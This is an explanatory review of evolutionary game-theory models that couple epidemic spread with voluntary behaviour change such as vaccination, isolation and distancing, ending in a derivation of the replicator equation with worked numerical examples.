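# Evolutionary game dynamics of behaviour change during epidemics

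## Epidemic models, games and the feedback between them

Evolutionary game models of epidemics describe both how an infection spreads and how people change their behaviour in response. While few people are infected, ordinary life carries little risk and precautions seem hardly worth the trouble. As infections rise, ordinary life becomes riskier, and more people isolate, keep their distance, wear masks or vaccinate. These precautions reduce transmission, so infections fall. Staying at home is then as burdensome as before but averts less danger, so people return to their usual habits, and the infection can spread again.

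There are many historical examples of the first half of this loop, in which disease changes behaviour. Funk, Salathé and Jansen (2010), in *Modelling the influence of human behaviour on the spread of infectious diseases*, recall that hundreds of thousands of people fled the Indian city of Surat in the mid-1990s after a presumed outbreak of plague, and that face masks became widespread in the areas that SARS reached. Researchers have also observed "prevalence-elastic" behaviour for measles and HIV, meaning that people protect themselves more as the disease becomes more common. The second half, in which behaviour changes the epidemic, is harder to establish because people might change their habits too little to matter. Bayham, Kuminoff and colleagues, in *Measured voluntary avoidance behaviour during the 2009 A/H1N1 epidemic*, found that Americans voluntarily spent less time in public places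 during the swine flu epidemic, and that the shift was large enough that it could have lowered the total number of cases.

The models mostly represent voluntary choices of this kind. Funk and colleagues use the example of a school to distinguish these choices from imposed measures. A parent who keeps a child at home during an outbreak makes a choice that such a model can represent, whereas an order to close the school removes that choice.

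### Two models of infection

The simplest epidemic models sort people by health status and track the flows between the groups. Let S be the share of the population that is susceptible and I the share that is infected, called the prevalence. If people mix at random, contacts between susceptible and infected people are proportional to SI. The incidence, or rate of new infections, is then βSI, where β is the infection rate. Infected people recover at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average.

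In the SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible), recovery gives no immunity, and people who recover can catch the disease again at once:

dS/dt = −βSI + γI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

One case in a fully susceptible population infects β people per unit of time for an average duration of 1/γ. The product, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number R0: the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody takes precautions. Since S = 1 − I, one equation is enough. If the average length of an infection serves as the unit of time, a convention that de Meijere and Martin (2025), in *Incentives for self-isolation based on incidence rather than prevalence*, also adopt, the SIS model becomes

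dI/dt = R0(1 − I)I − I.

The first term is incidence and the second is recovery. Prevalence stops changing when they balance. Dividing both by I gives R0(1 − I) = 1, and hence the endemic level

I = 1 − 1/R0,

which is positive only if R0 is above 1. For R0 = 2 it is 1 − 1/2, or half the population. The reason is easy to check by hand. Each case could infect two people, but at that prevalence half of the people it might reach already have the disease, so it infects one on average and exactly replaces itself. At a prevalence of 40% each case infects 1.2 others and prevalence rises. At 60% each infects 0.8 and prevalence falls. The infection therefore settles at 50% from either side. If an infection lasts a week, incidence at that level is half the population per week, with an equal number recovering.

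The SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered), which goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, suits diseases that leave people immune. Recovered people enter a third group, R, and stay there:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Nothing replenishes S, so it falls as people are infected. Each case infects R0·S others, and prevalence peaks when that number drops to 1. For R0 = 2, this happens when half the population is still susceptible and about 15% are infected. The outbreak then fades out, leaving some people who never caught the disease. Incidence peaks earlier than prevalence because new infections start to slow while they still outnumber recoveries. People who watch new cases will therefore react at a different time from people who watch the total number of sick.

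Both models assume that β is constant, so people in them do not change their behaviour in response to the epidemic. *Co-Evolution of Behavior Change and Infectious Disease Transmission Dynamics* (Li and Xiao, 2025) sorts the ways of adding such a response into three families: making the infection rate a decreasing function of prevalence, splitting the population into groups that behave differently, and using a game to determine who adopts which behaviour. The first is the easiest, but it treats caution as automatic, typically with no delay and no burden on the people who are cautious. In several of the models of this type that Li and Xiao review, the behavioural response does not alter R0, because it is absent when prevalence is close to zero. Caution of this sort therefore cannot stop an epidemic from starting, although it can change its size.

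Suppose that in an SIS model with R0 = 2, some people adopt precautions, so that a case in an otherwise susceptible population infects 1.5 people instead of 2. The endemic level drops from 50% to 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. If the danger of normal life is proportional to prevalence, it also falls by a third, while the precautions remain just as inconvenient. Whether someone who took precautions at 50% prevalence continues at 33% depends on how the danger compares with the inconvenience, a comparison left out of models that treat precautions as a reflex response to prevalence.

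### Protection as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Chris Bauch, a mathematician who did much to bring it into epidemiology, compared it to poker in an interview for the Centre of Excellence for Early Childhood Development's *The Vaccination Game* (2005), saying that players pick their strategies according to what they think others will do. A strategy is an available course of action, such as vaccinating or not. A payoff is what a strategy is worth to the person who uses it. In epidemics it is usually negative, since both falling ill and avoiding illness have drawbacks.

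Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, model smallpox vaccination as a game. Fears of bioterrorism had led the United States to consider offering the vaccine to the public before any attack. Each person in the model either vaccinates in advance or waits and seeks vaccination only if an attack occurs. Payoffs are measured as risks of death. The vaccine kills about one recipient in a million. Waiting carries no risk unless there is an attack, which they assume has a probability of 1%. If there is one, a person who waited may catch smallpox, which kills 30% of those infected, before the emergency vaccination campaign reaches them.

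The more people vaccinate in advance, the more slowly smallpox spreads after an attack, and the safer it is to have waited. With these numbers, vaccinating in advance and waiting carry equal risk when a person who waited has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of infection after an attack. In the epidemic model, that happens when 19% of the population has vaccinated, and nobody can then reduce their risk by switching strategy. At lower coverage vaccinating is safer, so more people should want it, while at higher coverage waiting is safer.

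A state with that property is a Nash equilibrium, in which no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour, but it need not be a good state. Bauch and colleagues calculated that 47% coverage minimises total expected deaths, including those from the vaccine. Voluntary choice results in 54% more expected deaths than that optimum. The average risk of death at the equilibrium is one in a million, the same as if everyone had been vaccinated, so people who decline the vaccine cancel the whole benefit of the protection that others provide.

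Economists call this free riding. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* states that it appears when the burden of a precaution on a person is greater than the private benefit, but less than the private benefit plus the benefit to everyone else. Free riding doesn't require ignorance or malice, since each person in the smallpox game knows the risks and weighs them correctly.

The prisoner's dilemma, a common comparison in this literature, is slightly misleading because its selfish option has the higher payoff whatever others do. In the smallpox game, vaccination has the higher payoff as long as few others have chosen it, so self-interest leads to some protection, though too little. The same holds for masks and distancing, which benefit a person much more when nobody else is careful and prevalence is high than when nearly everyone is careful and there is little infection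 left to avoid.

Bauch and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the exact figures by redrawing their parameters at random 100,000 times. Equilibrium coverage never exceeded the optimum, but the average shortfall was smaller than before, with 48% coverage against 65% and 22% more deaths. The direction of the result is therefore much more robust than its size. Polls at the time fit the theory poorly, since about 60% of Americans said they would choose the vaccine. The model reproduces that figure if people put the chance of an attack at 4.7% instead of 1%. This explanation is plausible and could be tested with polls about perceived risk, but it also shows how easily a model can be made to match the data by adjusting an unmeasured perception.

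If a childhood vaccine works perfectly, the disease cannot persist once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R0, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. Above that coverage, an unvaccinated child runs practically no risk of infection. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, point out that even the slightest risk from the vaccine then outweighs the risk from infection. Parents who consider only their own child will therefore keep coverage below the level that would eliminate the disease.

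### Why a fixed equilibrium is not enough

The smallpox game has one round, because people decide in advance and cannot undo a vaccination. *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods* (Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues, 2019) separates one-off games like this from iterative ones, in which people decide repeatedly during the epidemic. Distancing is iterative, since a person can stay in one week and go out the next.

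The payoffs change as the epidemic progresses. Suppose staying home is the better choice only when prevalence is above 5%. In an SIR outbreak that peaks above that level, prevalence crosses it once while rising and once while falling, so the better choice changes twice within one epidemic. An equilibrium computed for one week's prevalence is out of date by the next. Because people's choices also affect prevalence, the course of the epidemic and the best response to it have to be worked out together.

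Two assumptions about how people solve this problem seem unrealistic. The first is that they foresee the whole epidemic and everyone else's reaction to it, which is very demanding. The second is that they respond perfectly to current prevalence, which would make the entire population go out as usual at 4.9% and stay in at 5.1%.

Evolutionary game theory replaces the calculation with a process of adjustment. It began in biology, where Maynard Smith and Price used it in 1973 to explain restraint in fights between animals. Payoffs were numbers of offspring, so successful strategies spread through reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the evolution need not be biological and can be a change in beliefs and norms over time, which is the sense that matters for epidemics. People compare their outcomes with those of others and sometimes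 copy a behaviour that seems to have a higher payoff. Compliance, the share of people who use the protective behaviour, then rises while protection has the higher payoff and falls while it has the lower one, at a speed that depends on the size of the difference. The standard form of this rule is the replicator equation.

To copy others, people need only some idea of how the alternatives compare at the moment, not a forecast or an epidemic model. But copying takes time, so behaviour lags behind the infection. In the example with the 5% threshold, compliance starts to climb when prevalence crosses 5%, but it may still be low several weeks later, when infections are far above that level. After prevalence drops back below 5%, many people may still be staying in, and they abandon the habit gradually. This lag can lead to overshoots and repeated waves, which a static analysis cannot produce.

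In a mixed Nash equilibrium, both behaviours have the same payoff, so imitation favours neither and compliance can remain constant. The static theory does not establish whether a population that starts elsewhere will reach this equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, static concepts of evolutionary stability correspond imperfectly at best to the stability of an actual process of change. An epidemic makes the question harder because infection levels must also settle.

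### How the field developed

Fine and Clarkson argued in 1986 that self-interested vaccination falls short of what is best for the community. Bauch and colleagues turned this argument into static games in 2003 and 2004, and later work built on them. In 2005, Bauch introduced a dynamic model in which parents imitate one another's vaccination decisions while the disease spreads. *Spontaneous behavioural changes in response to epidemics* (Poletti, Caprile and colleagues, 2009) extended imitation from vaccination to the precautions people take on their own during an outbreak. Vaccination remained the main subject for another decade and was the intervention in most of the studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed in 2019. By then, imitation had largely displaced models in which people judge only by their own experience. COVID-19 shifted attention to distancing, masks and isolation, the only defences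 available to most people in the first year. De Meijere and Martin's model of self-isolation is part of this later work. They describe the literature as growing rapidly, but the behaviour of its models as "only partially understood". More recent work has also turned to prediction. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) adds a stage to the SIR model for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

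## The payoffs: infection risk, the cost of isolating and what people perceive

Imitation favours the behaviour with the higher payoff, so a model has to put a number on each behaviour before anything can spread. Poletti, Caprile and colleagues (2013), in *Uncoordinated Human Responses During Epidemic Outbreaks*, use the simplest workable scheme. Normal behaviour carries a risk of infection proportional to prevalence. Protective behaviour carries a smaller risk plus a fixed cost:

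payoff of normal behaviour = −m_n·I

payoff of protective behaviour = −k − m_a·I

The constants m_n and m_a convert prevalence into expected harm, without and with protection, and k is the cost of the precautions per unit of time. Subtracting the first payoff from the second gives

payoff difference = (m_n − m_a)·I − k.

With no disease, the payoff difference is −k, so people who take precautions are worse off. The difference rises linearly with prevalence and reaches zero at a threshold of k/(m_n − m_a). Above that threshold, people who take precautions are better off.

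Suppose precautions cost 2 units a week and an infection costs 100. The weekly probability of infection is 0.5·I for people who behave normally and 0.1·I for people who protect themselves. Then m_n is 50, m_a is 10, and the threshold prevalence is 2/(50 − 10), or 5%. At 2% prevalence, normal behaviour has a payoff of −1 and protection has a payoff of −2.2, so the difference (protection minus normal) is −1.2. At 10%, the payoffs are −5 and −3, and the difference is +2. The unit is arbitrary. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold at 5% but doubles every payoff difference, so people switch faster.

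*Coupled Evolutionary Behavioral and Disease Dynamics under Reinfection Risk* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022) breaks the constants into their components. The harm from normal behaviour is the loss from an infection times the probability of catching one, and protection multiplies that probability by a factor α between 0 and 1. In the example α is 0.2, so precautions block four fifths of the risk. If they blocked only a fifth, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. If the disease were four times as harmful, the threshold would fall from 5% to 1.25%.

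The threshold also depends on how infected people behave, since a healthy person is less likely to catch the disease from contacts who wear masks. With the values that Satapathi and colleagues use in their simulations, the threshold is 8.3% if no infected person takes precautions and 16.7% if all of them do.

An epidemic may never reach the threshold. With R0 = 1.4, the value that Poletti and colleagues use for the 2009 swine flu, an outbreak in which nobody reacts peaks with about 4.5% of the population infected. A population with a 5% threshold would behave normally throughout, and the model would reduce to an SIR model.

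Infection risk rises roughly linearly with prevalence only while the risk is small, because a probability cannot exceed one. *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay* (2026) instead uses a curve that flattens as prevalence rises.

### The cost of isolating

Schecter (2020), in *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory Analysis of an Epidemic Model*, describes k as lost income and lost social contact. People who keep their distance or wear masks bear such costs for as long as they keep up the habit, and they can drop it on any day, so a cost per week makes sense. Isolating after a positive test is more like a commitment of a certain length. de Meijere and Martin therefore multiply a daily cost by the expected duration. In their model, people leave isolation either by recovering, at rate μ, or by giving up early, at rate μ_Q. The average stay is 1/(μ + μ_Q), which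 gives

payoff of isolating = −k/(μ + μ_Q),

where k is now the cost per day. If recovery takes ten days on average and people also give up at a rate of one in ten per day, the average stay is five days. At 3 units a day, isolating costs 15 units instead of the 30 it would cost if everyone stayed until they recovered. Early exits thus make isolation more acceptable, although they also release people who are still infectious.

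De Meijere and Martin list the costs of isolating as wages lost because people cannot commute, the burden of reorganising the household, and time away from friends and relatives. Their formula treats every day as equally costly, which is probably too simple. *Employment and Compliance with Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Recommendations*, a study of US workers, found that 7–10 days away from work would be a problem for those on low incomes, while a month would also strain those on middle incomes. If someone's savings cover the first week but not the fourth, the cost grows faster than the duration. Workers who had no paid sick leave, or who could not work from home, were also more likely to expect serious financial problems. A single value of k averages over these differences between people.

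In *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance*, Bodas and Peleg (2020) asked Israelis whether they would stay in quarantine if a medical official asked them to, with and without state compensation for lost wages. In late February 2020, when the country had five confirmed cases, 94% said yes with compensation and under 57% without it. In the third week of March, with 677 confirmed cases, the figures were 96% and 71%.

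Both changes are in the direction that the payoff difference implies, since losing compensation raises the cost of isolating and a growing outbreak raises the perceived harm. Their sizes are less certain, because the surveys measured intentions rather than behaviour. Respondents were also asked about isolating without compensation immediately after being asked about isolating with it, which may have exaggerated the difference. Trust in the health ministry's instructions rose from 53% to 75% between the two surveys, which could explain part of the increase.

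By January 2022, according to *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling*, only 81% of Israelis intended to comply if they were compensated, and 38% if they were not. Worry about COVID-19 had dropped to 42%, its lowest level in the series. Isolation may have become harder to bear, or infection less frightening. Either change raises the ratio of k to m_n − m_a, and the threshold depends only on that ratio, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

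Some influences on the decision to isolate are hard to express as a cost. *Decision to self-isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK*, a review of British research, lists trust, the quality of official guidance and people's confidence that they could manage isolation among the factors that mattered.

### What people believe about the risk

People act on the risk they perceive, which can differ from the real risk. Catalano, Paarporn and Gracy (2025), in *Game-theoretic Social Distancing in Competitive Bi-Virus SIS Epidemics*, assume that people know roughly how many others are infected but not their own chance of infection. Their payoffs multiply prevalence by a "perceived risk factor" and omit how much protection distancing actually gives, so if distancing became twice as effective, people in the model would be no more inclined to distance. Liu, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Changes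 in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic*, avoid this by applying the perception factor to a risk that already includes the transmission rate and the effectiveness of the precautions.

People who perceive the risk as ω times its true size start to protect themselves when prevalence reaches the true threshold divided by ω. In the example, people who perceive twice the true risk switch at a prevalence of 2.5%, and those who perceive half of it switch at 10%. The effect is the same whether they misjudge the number of cases, their own chance of infection or the severity of the disease.

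People may underestimate or overestimate their risk of infection. In *People at Risk of Influenza Pandemics*, Xu and Peng (2015) surveyed Beijing residents before and during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, who rated their own risk of infection lower than their community's. People with this optimistic bias could react too late even if they knew the exact prevalence. By contrast, Nardin, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Planning horizon affects prophylactic decision-making and epidemic dynamics*, recall that people in Guangzhou stayed indoors or wore masks during the 2003 SARS outbreak, although China recorded only about 5,300 cases.

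A constant ω may describe fear of a rare but severe disease poorly. Nardin and colleagues instead raise prevalence to the power 1/κ. With κ = 1.5, people perceive a true prevalence of 10% as 22%, about double, and a true prevalence of 1% as 4.6%, more than four times as high. The 5% threshold then corresponds to a true prevalence of 1.1%.

### Current cases, new cases and memory

A healthy person's immediate risk of infection depends on prevalence, the number of people who are infectious now, but news reports often give incidence, the number of new cases. De Meijere and Martin let people respond to a weighted mix of the two. If time is measured in average infection lengths, incidence early in an outbreak with R0 = 2 is almost twice the prevalence when nobody isolates, so people who follow new cases get a stronger signal. Once the outbreak is shrinking, incidence is below prevalence, and these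 people relax sooner than those who follow prevalence. When infection levels are steady, the two measures are equal and the choice between them has no effect.

People may also remember earlier cases. Poletti and colleagues replace I in the payoffs with a perceived prevalence M, which follows the equation

dM/dt = incidence − νM.

Perceived prevalence, M, rises with new infections and fades at rate ν as people forget them. Actual prevalence, I, follows the same equation with the recovery rate γ in place of ν, so the two coincide if the rates are equal and M and I start at the same value. If memory fades more slowly than people recover, M still includes people who are well again. At steady infection levels, M equals (γ/ν)·I. With an infection that lasts 2.8 days and a memory of 7 days, perceived prevalence is then 2.5 times actual prevalence, and M reaches a 5% threshold when actual prevalence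 is 2%.

A longer memory in this equation therefore also makes people more fearful. Poletti and colleagues found that longer memory leads to more protection and a lower peak, but this effect comes partly from how long people remember and partly from how large the epidemic seems to them.

The version in *Modeling the effects of information-dependent vaccination behavior on meningitis transmission* (2020) separates the two:

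dM/dt = a(hI − M).

The average length of memory is 1/a. Under-reporting lowers the factor h, called information coverage, while media attention and rumour raise it. If prevalence is constant, M settles at hI however long the memory is.

With h = 1 and a memory of two weeks, if prevalence jumps from zero to 10% and stays there, perceived prevalence passes the 5% threshold only after about ten days. If the infection later vanished overnight, people would need another ten days to feel safe enough to drop their precautions. Memory of this kind delays caution and then prolongs it, and this delay adds to the time people need to copy one another.

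Both equations give the newest infections the most weight, as if people heard of them at once. In practice, people often hear of an infection only when someone is diagnosed or dies. *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025) allows for this delay by using a general weighting of past infections, which can give the most weight to infections from some time ago. *Information-related changes in contact patterns may trigger oscillations in the endemic prevalence* (2013) covers a range of such weightings, from exponential fading to a fixed delay. Information can also be local. Cascante-Vega, Torres-Florez and colleagues (2022), in *How disease risk awareness modulates transmission*, compare people who know the prevalence in the whole population with people who see only whether their own contacts are ill.

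Memory can keep people alarmed when there is hardly any disease. In *The Effect of Risk Perception on the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic Influenza Dynamics*, Poletti, Ajelli and Merler (2011) report that Italian purchases of antiviral drugs peaked at about 35 doses per 100,000 people per week in late July 2009, when there was no substantial flu activity. In their model of the autumn wave, perceived prevalence starts above the threshold while actual prevalence is close to zero, so people are cautious from the outset. They relax as the early alarm fades, even though real cases are rising. Drug purchases are good evidence that people were concerned, but not that they also reduced their contacts.

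### Why would an infected person isolate?

A susceptible person who takes precautions lowers their own risk of infection. Someone already infected cannot benefit in this way until they recover, so they bear the burden of isolating while the benefits go mostly to others. The term −m_n·I, which represents the danger of catching the disease, therefore cannot explain why an infected person would isolate. Even so, in some models infected people's willingness to isolate rises with prevalence.

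In De Meijere and Martin's model, only infected people isolate, and the payoff of refusing falls as prevalence and incidence rise. They attribute this to "responsibility towards the community". This is plausible if the payoff represents guilt or social disapproval, which may well grow as an outbreak gets worse, but not if it represents the harm that one person does, because each case in the SIS model infects fewer people as prevalence rises. Somebody who cared about the people they might infect would have the strongest reason to isolate at the start of an outbreak, when the model's payoffs give them the weakest.

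A better defence is another of their assumptions, that opinions about isolation spread through the whole population and people do not change their minds when they learn they are infected. Most people would then form their opinion while healthy, when rising prevalence threatens them personally, and act on it once they fall ill.

Eksin, Shamma and Weitz (2017), in *Disease dynamics in a stochastic network game*, give sick people a motive to protect others. Everyone in their model values normal social life. Healthy people weigh that value against the risk from infected contacts who take no precautions, scaled by their aversion to risk. Infected people weigh it against the risk they pose to healthy contacts who take no precautions, scaled by an empathy constant. In one example, a sick person has three healthy contacts, all behaving normally, and isolates if three times the empathy constant exceeds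 the value of normal life. With only one healthy contact, the same person might go out. The motive to isolate weakens as the disease spreads, because fewer contacts are left to infect. The reverse happens in de Meijere and Martin's model.

Satapathi and colleagues remove prevalence from the decision. Infected people in their model imitate only other infected people and have two constant payoffs, one for taking precautions and a lower one for going unprotected. Going unprotected might, for instance, mean breaking quarantine rules. Catalano and colleagues do the same and justify the lower payoff by strict lockdowns or social norms against going out while sick. *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* (2026) keeps this arrangement.

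Giving infected people constant payoffs is logically cleaner, but it fixes the outcome in advance. Since one constant is always larger than the other, imitation drives all infected people towards precautions, whatever the state of the epidemic. If the inequality were reversed, none of them would take any. The Israeli answers fit neither extreme, since many people's willingness to quarantine depended on compensation, and the share willing to do so without it grew along with the outbreak. But the questions were about quarantine in general, and most respondents had no reason to think they were infected.

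Liu and colleagues, by contrast, apply a single payoff difference to everyone, including recovered people. In the simulations, recovered people are immune for about three months on average and gain nothing from protection during that time. The simplification is much more plausible for habits such as wearing a mask, which people may keep up without thinking about their own health status, than for isolation after a positive test.

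### Does only the present risk matter?

In all these payoffs, people compare the current cost of precautions with the current risk. Eksin and colleagues assume this explicitly, arguing that the future course of an epidemic is too complex to work out. But even a rough idea of the future can change the decision.

Nardin and colleagues tested this by giving the people in their model a planning horizon, the length of time over which they add up their payoffs. These people assume that prevalence will stay at its present level, and they account for the time they expect to spend healthy, ill and immune. One of the two simulated diseases lasts eight time steps on average and leaves no lasting harm. Each step is worth 1 to a healthy or recovered person, 0.95 to someone taking precautions and 0.6 to someone who is ill.

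An illness lowers a person's payoff by about 3.2 units (8 × 0.4), as much as 64 steps of precautions. With a horizon of one step, almost all of this loss lies beyond the horizon, so people never protect themselves. With a horizon of 30 steps, precautions lower the payoff by at most 1.5 units, which is worthwhile if infection is likely enough. With a horizon of 90 steps, the loss from precautions can reach 4.5 units, more than the loss from illness, so people prefer to "get it over with" and live without precautions afterwards. If recovered people are worse off than they were before infection, protection is worthwhile at a lower prevalence and over a wider range of horizons.

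*Adaptive human behavior in epidemics* reports a similar pattern for the epidemic as a whole. Its simulations produced the fewest infections when people planned 20–25 days ahead. In other models, such as *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026), people add up the costs of infection and prevention over time.

The linear payoffs are less short-sighted than a horizon of one step because they count the whole cost of an illness at the moment of infection, but they omit the chance of catching the disease later anyway. Suppose that, in the original example, someone who avoids infection this week still has a 60% chance of catching the disease later in the outbreak. Avoiding infection this week would then save 40 units on average instead of 100, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 12.5%.

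Nardin and colleagues also found cases in which people protect themselves only at intermediate prevalence. When the disease is rare, precautions are not worth the trouble, and when it is very common, infection seems unavoidable even with them. A linear payoff difference cannot make people drop precautions at high prevalence, because it only rises with prevalence.

The error from comparing only present costs and risks depends on immunity. In an SIS model, recovery brings no immunity, so people gain nothing by being infected early and the error is small. In an SIR model, where recovered people are immune, the comparison overstates the reason to be careful, unless a vaccine is likely to arrive soon and people who delay infection may avoid it altogether.

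## From payoff differences to strategy shifts: deriving the replicator equation

The payoff difference shows which behaviour is better at a given moment, but predicting how many people will have switched a week later also requires a rule for how individuals change their behaviour. Imitation models include such a rule. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) applies it to vaccination. Each person samples others at a constant rate. If a sampled person behaves differently and has a higher payoff, the sampler switches to that behaviour with a probability proportional to the payoff gain.

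Let D be the payoff difference, s the number of people that each person samples per week, and θ the probability of switching per unit of gain. Suppose that D is positive, so that protection is the better choice. People who behave normally make up a share 1 − x of the population. Each of them samples s others a week, of whom a share x take precautions, and each comparison with such a person leads to a switch with probability θD. The flow from normal to protective behaviour is therefore

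(1 − x) · s · x · θD.

Nobody switches in the other direction, because people who take precautions never sample anyone who is better off. When D is negative, only people who take precautions switch, and compliance falls by x · s · (1 − x) · θ|D| per week. One formula covers both cases:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)D, where κ = sθ.

This is the replicator equation. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) and *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) derive it from the same balance of flows.

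In the earlier example with a 5% threshold, D is 2 at a prevalence of 10%. Suppose that 20% of people comply, everyone samples two others a week, and θ is 0.25. A non-complier who samples a complier then switches with probability θD = 0.5. Compliance initially rises by 0.8 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, a week. Sampling twenty people a week, with a tenth of the chance of switching each time, would give the same κ of 0.5. How κ is divided between the sampling rate and θ matters only because θD is a probability and cannot exceed one. With θ = 0.25, it reaches one at a prevalence of 15%, and above that the equation makes people switch faster than the rule allows.

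The sign of D determines whether compliance rises or falls. The speed of change depends on the size of D, on κ, and on the factor x(1 − x), which measures how often people with different behaviours meet. This factor is 0.25 at 50% compliance but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same payoff difference changes compliance about 25 times faster at 50%. Change is slow at 1% because people who behave normally rarely meet anyone to copy, and at 99% because few people are left to convert.

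Values of κ from different papers are not directly comparable. Bauch and Bhattacharyya factor the cost of infection out of the payoffs and into κ, so a more harmful disease has a higher κ in their model. De Meijere and Martin also divide by the recovery rate. They consider values between 0 and 50 plausible but cite no source. Schecter notes that researchers have done little work on how to determine such parameters.

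### How long a switch takes

If D is constant, the equation is easy to solve. Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) leaves κD on the right, while the left side becomes the rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of compliance. The odds therefore grow exponentially:

x/(1 − x) = (initial odds) · exp(κDt).

With κ = 0.5 and D = 2 per week, the odds of compliance multiply by about 2.7 every week. Going from 1% compliance (odds of 1 to 99) to 50% (even odds) takes ln 99, or about 4.6 weeks. Starting from 0.01%, it takes 9.2 weeks. Most of the change comes late. Compliance is still only 9% halfway through the 4.6 weeks, so an observer might conclude that people were not responding.

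In an epidemic D changes all the time, but the same calculation works if we replace κDt with κ times the accumulated payoff difference. Compliance falls while D is negative, so a longer quiet period delays people's reaction to the danger that follows. Suppose compliance starts at 1% and D is −1 for four weeks before it jumps to 2. Compliance drops to 0.14% in those four weeks, then takes two weeks to get back to 1% and another 4.6 to reach 50%.

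Schecter calls behaviour of this kind "sticky". In one simulation, taking precautions is the better choice above a prevalence of 10%, and behaviour changes on a time scale 200 times faster than the epidemic's. Even so, the population switches to precautions only after prevalence has risen to about 18%, and drops them only after it has fallen to about 5%. Faster imitation does not remove the lag, because it also makes people abandon precautions faster while the risk is low, leaving fewer cautious people to copy when the risk returns.

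### Behaviours that cannot return

People can only copy what somebody already does, so dx/dt is zero when nobody complies (x = 0) and when everybody complies (x = 1), however large the payoff difference. Both states are therefore rest points.

A rest point need not be stable, however. Near zero compliance, if D is positive, the few people who take precautions attract imitators and compliance rises. If D is negative, their number shrinks again. At 100% compliance the reverse holds, and the rest point is unstable if D is negative. De Meijere and Martin's model, for example, has a rest point at which there is no disease and everyone is willing to isolate. It is never stable, because without disease anyone who refuses to isolate is better off, and others follow.

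The equation also lets the number of people taking precautions fall below one without reaching zero. With no disease, the payoff difference in the running example is −2. If compliance starts at 1% and κ is 0.5, the equation gives less than one compliant person in a country of 10 million after 12 weeks. In reality the habit would have died out, and nobody could copy it. In the equation it starts to recover as soon as D turns positive, although it needs more than 16 weeks to reach 50% at D = 2. De Meijere and Martin prevent extinction in their simulations by forbidding any switch that would eliminate a behaviour. Other models let people try behaviours they have not seen in others.

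### Infection changes the mix too

Compliance among healthy people can rise without anyone changing their mind. People who behave normally catch the disease sooner and leave the susceptible group, so those who remain are more cautious on average. Poletti and colleagues describe this as natural selection embedded in the transmission process.

To derive its size, let x be the share of susceptible people who take precautions, and q their risk of infection relative to that of people who behave normally. Each susceptible person who behaves normally becomes infected at rate βI, and each one who takes precautions at rate qβI. The ratio of cautious to normal people, which is the odds x/(1 − x), therefore grows at rate (1 − q)βI. Adding imitation gives

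dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − q)βI + κD].

In the running example, the weekly risk of infection is 0.5·I for people who behave normally and 0.1·I for those who protect themselves, so the selection term is 0.4·I. At 10% prevalence, this is 0.04 per week, while the imitation term is 1 per week at κ = 0.5. With that κ, selection lowers the prevalence at which compliance starts to rise only slightly, from 5% to 4.9%. If imitation were fifty times slower (κ = 0.01), compliance would start to rise at 2.5%. Whether a modeller can ignore selection therefore depends on how fast people imitate one another.

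In this model, susceptible people copy only other susceptible people, so Poletti and colleagues multiply the imitation term by S, the chance that a randomly met person is susceptible. Schecter leaves this factor out for simplicity. The factor halves the speed of imitation once half the population has been infected, so people respond more slowly to a given payoff difference late in an outbreak than at its start.

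### Who copies whom

Models differ in whose behaviour they track. De Meijere and Martin, who let everyone copy everyone, use one compliance level for all health states. This simplification is fairly reasonable because people in their model isolate only after infection and recover at the same rate whether or not they isolate, so those who would comply catch the disease as often as those who would refuse. *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (2026) also uses a single compliance level, but people in its model follow a noisy choice rule instead of imitating others.

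Masks and distancing protect the people who use them, so assuming the same level of compliance among healthy and infected people can cause large errors. Suppose that 60% of healthy people take precautions, that these cut their risk of infection by four fifths, and that people keep their habits when they fall ill. Then only 23% of new cases will be people who take precautions. If 10% of the population is infected and 23% of them take precautions, overall compliance is 56%. If precautions reduce transmission equally whether the healthy or the infected person takes them, applying the 56% to both groups underestimates new infections by almost 30%, because it overstates compliance among infected people.

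In *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics*, Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues (2022) use separate replicator equations for susceptible and infected people, who copy only others in the same state of health. *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* has three such equations, one for susceptible people and one for those infected with each virus. Separate equations allow healthy and sick people to behave differently, but people must know whether those they copy are infected.

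Compliance among infected people follows the exponential formula exactly in Satapathi and colleagues' model, because their payoffs are constant. With the payoffs in the numerical example, D is 1, and going from 1% to 99% compliance takes 9.2 units of time. At one of the recovery rates used, an infection lasts ten units on average, so most of the original patients would recover before the group reached 99% compliance. The equations have no term for people whose habits differ from a group's average when they join or leave it. They therefore omit selection by infection, even though unprotected people in the model catch the disease faster.

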